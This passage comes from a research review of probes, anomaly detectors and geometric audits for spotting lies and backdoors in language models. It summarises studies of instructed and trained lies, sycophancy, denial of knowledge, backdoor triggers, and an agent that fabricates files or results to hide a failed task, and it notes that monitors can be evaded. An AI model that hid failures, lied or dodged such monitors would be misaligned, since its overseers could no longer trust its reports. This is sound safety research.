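In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well such directions generalize. They trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other (0.5 is guessing). Probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

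The probes did equally badly on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. That dataset labeled true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. They aren't lies by the definition above, so a probe that fails to flag them isn't necessarily wrong. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, as one might expect when the labels are partly reversed.

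A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Some shared directions therefore exist, but training on one kind of truth doesn't reliably find them. Ying and colleagues could predict which probes would transfer from the angle between their directions, provided they measured it in the right way. For two probe directions a and b, they used

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ records how much the test activations vary along each direction and how these variations go together. This explained 98% of the differences in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100, so the ordinary cosine mostly compares parts of the probes that barely affect their scores. Σ comes from the new dataset, so the method can't predict transfer to a kind of lie that nobody has collected.

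The relation between these directions also depends on training. Llama's factual probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the model was trained as a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards.

### Falsehoods on instruction

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False", first correctly and then incorrectly as a "dishonest AI assistant". Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% under the honest prompt to 10% under the dishonest one. Linear probes could predict its answer from the middle layers under both prompts. The researchers infer that the model keeps the fact and reverses it later.

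That conclusion needs a further test. When the model obeys an instruction to lie, its answer is the opposite of the truth, so any probe that predicts one also predicts the other. Long and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each prompt. Applying the honest-prompt probe under the dishonest prompt could show whether it tracks the truth or the model's answer, because its predictions could no longer match both.

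They also broke the activations down into features with sparse autoencoders. Under the dishonest prompt, Llama's average features changed sharply between about layers 10 and 16, while the honest prompt and a neutral one gave nearly the same averages. But the dishonest prompt also sets a different task, so the change may represent an instruction to answer incorrectly, which Marks and Tegmark explicitly distinguish from falsehood. The study did not test whether changing these features changes the answers.

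*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) introduced a control for wrong answers. One copy of GPT-2 learned to answer questions correctly, except when a trigger word came first, when it learned to answer wrongly. A second copy, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. Both can give the same wrong answer, but only the first has also learned the right one. If their activations differ, the cause might be a conflict in the first copy between the wrong answer it gives and the right one it learned.

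Nyoma's measure treats the activations for one prompt as a table with a row for each token. A standard decomposition splits the table into perpendicular patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The residual rank is the share of the total strength that lies outside the top eight:

1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

A higher value means that the activations spread over more dimensions. In the smaller GPT-2, the value averaged 0.165 for triggered wrong answers, 0.077 for the naive liar's wrong answers and 0.076 for correct answers. The figures were similar in a medium-sized GPT-2.

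The trigger confounds this comparison because only the deceptive prompts contain it. A table with 12 rows has at most 12 patterns, and four of them count towards the residual rank. Three more tokens would raise that count to seven. The two conditions without a trigger have almost the same score, as we would expect if the trigger caused the whole difference. Training the naive liar with the same trigger word would be a fairer control.

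Nyoma also tested three ordinary chat models. In every pair of answers to the same question, the residual rank was higher when a role-play prompt told the model to give a false answer. In two of the models, this also held for a bluffing game in which the model had to mislead the user with a falsehood it made up itself. These prompts are also longer than the honest ones. For one model, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, and the residual rank was still higher for the lie on all 20 questions. However, the padding was a repeated "Note:", and repeated tokens probably produce similar activations, so they add length without many new patterns.

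A separate probe for deception, trained on one of three model families, also worked on the other two. When Nyoma padded the prompts to match their lengths, the probe still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, but transfer between Phi-3 and the other two failed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, for example, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to near 0. It is unclear whether the drop reflects a dependence on length or Phi-3's unusual sensitivity to the padding.

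### The same denial, true and false

Al Zami and colleagues controlled the wording of the answer more tightly. They used Liars' Bench, a benchmark with a part that asks models whether they know the answers to hazardous questions. Llama 3.3 70B told 139 lies on that part, and 125 of them were denials of knowledge it had shown elsewhere. A rule that flags every denial as a lie therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

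This rule exposed a weakness in directions based on personas. Researchers make such a direction by having the model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracting the average activation for the honest characters from that for the deceptive ones. Al Zami and colleagues built one from characters who deny what they know. It flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, so it mostly detected the act of denying.

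They then compared only answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. To do this, they built a knowledge direction. Claude Opus, another language model, wrote 60 general questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers placed the same denials after every question, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets as the direction. Because the denials were the same in both sets, their wording can't contribute to it.

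The table shows how well each direction separates lies from honest denials. The last column gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceed.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Best persona direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

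The knowledge direction clearly beats chance in two models and narrowly beats it in a third. Gemma's figures are based on only 34 lies and answers that share just their opening sentence. Random directions do surprisingly well, probably because the lies and the honest denials follow different questions. The knowledge direction may partly reflect topic for the same reason, and a text classifier could distinguish the two sets of questions used to build it 95% of the time.

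If the result holds up, researchers can identify a lie without finding any internal state of deceiving. They can look for an activation indicating that the model knows the answer, combined with a denial in the text. This works only for lies about knowledge. Of the detectors Al Zami and colleagues tested, none was reliable for general use when false alarms were limited to 1% of honest answers. The best one caught 47% of the lies.

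### Before an agent hides a failure

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told the model to deceive or pressured it to do so. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead gave Qwen3-14B, acting as an agent, tasks it could not properly complete, for example because a download tool was broken or a file did not exist. Sometimes the agent reported the problem, and sometimes it invented a file or a result. The team marked the first step at which a run became visibly honest or deceptive, and used only activations from before that step.

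Their detector averages the activations over these earlier steps and compares the result with two reference groups, one from honest runs and one from deceptive runs. The distance it uses is learned, since they trained a network to make the two groups as distinguishable as possible. On 500 new runs, half of them deceptive, the AUROC was 0.89. It was 0.90 when they left out the last seven steps before the decision. The second test requires runs with at least eight earlier steps, so the two scores may not cover the same runs.

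Detectors given only the first step of a run did no better than chance, and after ten steps they averaged 0.80. This fits a gradual drift towards deception, but it also fits a simpler account in which some runs go worse than others and the activations reflect that. The study doesn't report how well someone could predict the outcome from what the agent had written so far, which would be the natural baseline.

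Li and colleagues also steered the runs that the detector flagged, adding the difference between the honest and deceptive averages at every layer. Of 216 flagged runs that would have ended in deception, 121 became honest, but 13 of 48 flagged runs that would have been honest became deceptive. The intervention affects behaviour, though without a comparison to random directions it is hard to say how much of the effect depends on this particular direction. The labels also describe what the agent did and, as the researchers acknowledge, don't establish that it intended to deceive anyone, let alone that it already intended to seven steps earlier.

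### Why labelled lies are hard to get

A learned signature is only as reliable as the examples it is learned from. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because the label depends on what a model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

Some deceptive behaviour may be closer to a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to change their beliefs. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise have learned only to respond to the name. The same doubt applies to Nyoma's triggered model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect deception that models don't put into words, but its tests include models trained to answer wrongly after a male first name or a time in the afternoon.

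Role-play creates a different ambiguity, because a false statement may be fiction rather than a lie. One benchmark casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility and has the president ask whether there was a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but surrounded the denial with descriptions of its rigid posture and unflinching gaze, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, so it may have been writing for a reader who knew the scene was invented.

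A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If the prompt changed its belief, "I am Qwen" is an honest error. Asking the model doesn't settle this, since a model keeping up a lie would give the same answer.

Researchers can look for deception in a model's written reasoning, but this finds only what the model writes down. They can also train models to hold a secret and deny it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said, so they trained 13 new models whose reasoning states the hidden belief. One treats the user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies having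 any information about the user's gender.

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors based on activations or output probabilities. On models prompted to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest answers equal weight, was 0.81 to 0.85. On models newly trained to lie, it was 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. This drop is good evidence that success on prompted lies doesn't carry over to trained ones. A second language model that read the trained models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected those models for having readable reasoning.

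### Why lies may have nothing in common

Even with better labels, a detector can generalise only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives, as Smith and colleagues point out. They compare deception to a chess program's habit of playing discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another's attack. An opponent could learn to expect these moves, but the program may find each one by searching through possible positions, without any component that represents discovered attacks. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behaviour that has a different cause each time.

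The evidence so far suggests partial overlap. Ying and colleagues found some directions that many kinds of truth share and others that work for only one. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites a similar finding for types of deception, some of which overlap heavily.

Even a shared direction may predict lies without causing them. Nyoma added a direction that separated lies from honest answers to eight honest runs and got no coherent lie, and subtracting it from eight deceptive runs never restored the truth. In Ying and colleagues' steering experiments, directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while the most general direction made it slightly worse. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* also found that being able to detect deception does not mean being able to control it. Li and colleagues' agents are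 the exception, since steering changed what they did next.

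## Whether auditors can use expected geometry to find anomalies

Auditors can work out in advance roughly where the activations for dates, places and numbers should lie, and could treat departures as a warning sign, though they have no comparable reference for lying. No published study appears to have tested this kind of audit. The nearest evidence comes from detectors that compare activations with trusted examples but ignore distances in the domain.

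### Three checks on one fitted geometry

Suppose a company uses a language model to read contracts and report when each was signed. An auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Choose a domain with distances that don't depend on the model. Here the domain is dates, and the distance is the number of days between them.
2. Collect trusted inputs, such as ordinary contracts with known dates, and record the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the date.
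3. Fit the representation manifold to half of these activations.
4. Use the other half to find out how large deviations get when nothing is wrong, and set thresholds accordingly.
5. Apply the checks below to new inputs.

Modell's method for release dates can do the third step, and it also isolates the part of a new activation that encodes the date.

The off-manifold check measures how far a new activation lies from the trusted ones. For models that take images and text, *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) uses the average distance to the nearest few reference activations. It sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of normal activations, such as 1%, exceeds it. In the contract example, this check could reveal unfamiliar input, such as a contract in a language missing from the trusted set.

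The distance check compares the distances among several items with the expected distances. The auditor could measure the mismatch with the stress score of Tiblias and colleagues. If the dates from one year sat among those of another decade, someone might have tampered with the model or altered its training data.

The answer check decodes a value from the activation and compares it with the model's answer. If the activation encodes 3 March and the answer is 3 May, the model may have information that does not appear in its answer.

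### How many ordinary weekdays would look wrong

The weekday scatter that Gupta and colleagues measured gives an idea of how often checks against expected geometry would raise false alarms. Neighbouring days were 0.90 ring radii apart, with a root-mean-square scatter of 0.65 radii, or 0.23 after subtracting context.

Suppose the scatter is Gaussian and equal in both directions of the plane. An RMS scatter of s then gives a standard deviation of s/√2 along any one direction. The border with a neighbouring day is 0.45 radii away, so the chance of crossing it is

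P(Z > 0.45√2/s),

where Z is a standard normal variable. For s = 0.65 this is about 16%, and each day has two neighbours, so about a third of ordinary activations lie nearer to a wrong day. For s = 0.23 the chance is 0.3% per border.

If the auditor runs the off-manifold check by measuring an activation's distance from the stated day's centroid, the chance that an ordinary activation is more than r away is exp(−r²/s²). The auditor can use this formula to find the threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate.

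| | Raw activations | Context subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| RMS scatter (ring radii) | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary activations nearer a wrong day | about 33% | about 0.6% |
| Threshold for 5% false alarms (ring radii) | 1.13 | 0.40 |

With raw activations, the threshold is larger than the distance between neighbouring days, so an activation for "Monday" could sit exactly on Tuesday's centroid without being flagged. An auditor who instead flagged every activation closer to a wrong day's centroid than to its own would flag more than 3,000 of every 10,000 ordinary weekday activations, compared with about 60 after subtracting context. These figures are illustrative because they assume Gaussian scatter, which real activations may not have.

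The improvement depends on matched reference inputs. To subtract the effect of context, an auditor would have to run the model on seven versions of every suspicious input, one for each day. These versions are easy to make when the weekday ends a sentence, but harder when the rest of a contract depends on the date. And if a hidden trigger earlier in the text shifted the representations of all seven days in the same way, the subtraction would remove the evidence of it.

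An auditor can also reduce scatter by averaging 100 unrelated excerpts for each day, which cuts the random error in each centroid from 0.65 to 0.065 radii. That is precise enough for the distance check, which concerns the model as a whole, but an average can't identify a single unusual input.

### Detecting unusual activations without a map

Most research on unusual activations uses only the scatter of trusted examples. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

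√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the new activation, μ is the average trusted activation, and Σ records how the trusted activations vary in each direction and together. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which trusted activations hardly vary. As *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) explains, a large Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to a low probability under a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data. The method needs no calendar or atlas, so its results indicate how well the off-manifold check might work before domain distances add anything.

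Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted several such detectors to about 206,000 harmless examples per model and tested them on requests for harmful content, hateful text and attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards. The table shows the share of harmful examples each method caught when it also flagged 5% of the harmless ones. The middle column gives the best result among seven methods fitted without harmful examples, and the best method differs from model to model.

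| Model | Mahalanobis | Best without harmful examples | Probe trained on harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 45.8% | 69.4% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.9% | 45.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.8% | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 42.1% | 72.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.1% | 64.2% | 94.2% |

For these models, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91, which makes it look much better than the catch rates do. The detector is even less useful when anomalies are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs were harmful, the Mahalanobis detector for Llama 3 would catch 41 of the 100 and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

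Harmless inputs of kinds the detectors had not seen caused even more trouble. Chen and colleagues added everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. The AUROC of one of their own methods, which measures the distance to the nearest cluster of harmless examples, fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. It was below 0.5 in three of them, meaning the method tended to rate harmless inputs as more anomalous than harmful ones. Calibrating the method on 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUROC to at least 0.96. But the auditor then needs examples of the harm, and anomaly detection is appealing because it doesn't require them.

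### Models trained to err on cue

An auditor may care less about unusual inputs, such as harmful requests, than about familiar inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. Researchers call the search for such cases mechanistic anomaly detection. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created an early testbed for it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In one task, the prompt asks whether Alice or Bob thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. For Bob, the model learned to say yes whenever the city is east of Greenwich.

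Their detector applied Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of truth probes from all layers. It was trained only on Alice's easy questions and then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Its average AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. That is impressive for a detector trained without any examples of errors, but every prompt contained the name Alice or Bob, so a detector could succeed by reacting to the unfamiliar name.

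In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made this harder by giving each character 16 names. They fitted detectors on four of the Alice-like names and tested them on twelve others of each kind. In Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance then did worse or no better on every task except modular addition. Its average AUROC was 0.82 in Mistral and 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B.

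Detector performance varied much more between tasks than the averages suggest. On most arithmetic tasks, at least one detector was perfect or nearly perfect. When the task was to judge whether a review was positive, the detectors for Llama averaged 0.53, barely above chance, even though the model had learned to treat the two characters differently.

The detectors also responded more to the character in the prompt than to whether the answer was wrong. Mahalanobis distance still separated Alice's prompts from Bob's when both would give the same answer, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Mistral and 0.75 in Llama, slightly higher than when their answers differed. This is useful to an auditor who wants to know that the model has entered an unusual mode, but an auditor looking for wrong answers would find that many of the flags fall on correct ones.

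Changing the formula made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour method and 0.99 with those of a method that counts sparse-autoencoder features absent from the trusted data. No detector did well when the squared distance between the two characters' average activations was less than 1% of the total variance. A detector based on domain distances would probably face the same limit unless it isolated the relevant directions, as Modell's method does.

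An activation monitor should also beat simpler alternatives. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared monitors for harmful requests with each model's own refusals in 15 models. A monitor that used the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate. But this monitor mostly tracked the model's decision to refuse, and some of its extra catches were refusals that a keyword search had missed. So it would be least useful where the model is willing to comply.

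Activations at the end of the user's instruction were largely independent of the decision to refuse. But in every model, Latent Guard, the monitor that Mishra and colleagues tested, ranked harmful prompts less well at that position than a simple classifier based on words and word pairs. That classifier serves as a baseline, as does the floor that Garg calculated for place names, and an audit based on geometry would need one too.

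### Looking for tampering

An earlier version of the same model is a better reference for the distance check than a calendar, because clean models distort the calendar too. In Gemma, for example, "May" is out of place even though nobody tampered with the model. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, recommends keeping cryptographically signed records of the versions saved during training, so that auditors can detect unauthorised changes between them.

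An auditor comparing two versions of a model needs to know how much an innocent change would alter the geometry. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) calibrates for this using ordinary fine-tunes. The auditor has the suspect model's weights, the base model it came from and five clean fine-tunes of that base, but no examples of the backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on). In these experiments, the backdoor makes the model agree with whatever answer the user suggests. The method examines only the weights, without running the suspect model.

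Five references would be too few for a simple version of the distance check. If the auditor flagged any model whose representations of weekdays or cities had moved more than in all five clean fine-tunes, a sixth clean model would be wrongly flagged one time in six. The auditor would need 19 clean fine-tunes to bring this rule's false alarms down to 5%. With a more specific statistic, the auditor could use fewer, but only by making assumptions about how clean models vary.

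*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also compares a model with its base, but looks for the topic of the change. It ranks every token by how strongly its representation points in the directions the fine-tune taught the model to respond to. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top. Unlike a test on a fixed domain, this method doesn't require the auditor to guess in advance whether the tampering involves dates, places or something else.

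Some tests for backdoors use geometry, though not domain distances. Persistent homology joins points closer than some threshold, raises the threshold gradually, and records which loops appear and how long they last. *Be Persistent* (2024) compares these measurements for 70 image networks trained on clean data and 70 trained for each of several backdoor attacks. Almost all the attacks produced a detectable difference. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) applies persistent homology to the activations of language models under attack. Such tests need clean examples for comparison. They also ignore which point is which, so swapping Tuesday and Thursday on the weekly circle would leave the loop unchanged.

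The distance check could catch that swap, but it might miss other kinds of tampering. A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, so the geometry may look normal on all the auditor's prompts. Altering the training data may not change the distances either. The circle of months survived when Karkada and colleagues erased the statistics on how often months appear together, so someone could likewise remove text about one subject and leave the distances intact.

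Harmless causes can also distort the geometry. Todd and colleagues found that ordinary training on month arithmetic changed Llama's decimal circles. In Tiblias and colleagues' experiments, the fit of the expected shape correlated with task performance, so a poor fit may only mean that the model is bad at the task.

### When the decoded value contradicts the answer

The evidence is most encouraging for the answer check. The best probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on Alice's easy questions tended to identify the correct answer to Bob's hard ones, with an AUROC of 0.79. On the same test, probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The models' activations therefore contained much of the knowledge that their answers left out. However, probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answer instead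 of the correct one.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* comes closest to the proposed audit, because it uses a shape that other researchers had already found. Gemma 2 2B answered three-digit addition problems, and two trained probes read its activation at the equals sign. One probe predicts the first digit of the model's answer, and the other predicts the first digit of the correct sum. Each probe projects the activation onto a plane and converts its angle into a digit from 0 to 9. If the two digits differ, the detector predicts an error.

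Of five versions of the detector, some with other kinds of probe, most were more than 90% accurate on a test set in which half the answers were wrong. The circular probes read digits about as well as a small neural network with 512 hidden units, while a probe that placed the digits along a line failed. Assuming a circle therefore made a very simple probe sufficient, but a standard classifier with a separate direction for each digit did equally well without that assumption.

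The probes probably weren't doing the addition themselves, because the two numbers to be added were already easy to decode at layer 5, yet the probes couldn't recover the correct sum until much later. If the probes had been adding, a disagreement would reveal nothing about what the model had worked out. The researchers conclude that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the model sometimes fails to turn into output.

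These were ordinary errors, since nobody had trained or asked the model to get sums wrong. *RepProbe* (2026) found the same kind of gap in models that count repeated actions in videos. A linear probe on the final activation was more accurate than the model's answer, by 1.42 repetitions on average for Cosmos-Reason2. The answers tended towards a few numbers, although the model's final step could have read the better count from the same activation. In Llama's month arithmetic, too, the model represented the right total internally but gave the wrong month.

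A disagreement is thus good evidence that the model had better information than it gave, but weak evidence that it was concealing anything. To distinguish concealment from ordinary error, an auditor could check whether the errors favor a particular outcome. A model that misreads dates should do so whoever benefits, so one that misreports only the dates that would void a contract deserves a closer look.

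### Lies that leave the map intact

Most lies have nothing to do with the domain the auditor has chosen. If an agent invents the contents of a missing file, there is no reason to expect its representation of the days of the week to change. Even a lie about a date may leave the geometry of dates unchanged. If the model reads "3 March" correctly and then writes "3 May", the activation for the date can still be at the right distance from every other date. The off-manifold and distance checks would then miss the lie, and only the answer check could detect it.

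Auditors could instead look for a geometric signature of deception itself. *Curved Inference II* (2026) measures how sharply the path of a model's activations bends and how far it moves, and reports that this geometry varies with how strategic the model's responses are. But auditors have no independent standard for how curved an honest path should be, so they would have to derive the signature from labelled examples, and lies are hard to label reliably.

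The expected geometry can also be wrong for an honest model. An auditor who expected months to form a calendar circle would flag Llama for adding them in base 10, even though that method works. Tiblias and colleagues found that the shape can change with the question, so the trusted inputs have to match the task as well as the domain. A model can also be trained to evade this kind of monitor.

Auditors could test this directly with the hemisphere task in Mistral 7B, which learned Bob's rule. They could fit a map of cities on Alice's prompts and apply all three checks to Bob's. Sydney lies east of Greenwich, so the model should place it in the Northern Hemisphere for Bob. If a probe still decodes a latitude of 34° south, the answer check has found knowledge that the model's answer does not reflect. The test should include small towns that the model puts in the wrong hemisphere by mistake, because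 a useful audit has to distinguish those mistakes from Bob's errors. It should also compare the checks with Mahalanobis distance and a text-only classifier at the same false-alarm rate. If the map added nothing to these methods, auditors would have no reason to work out the expected geometry first.
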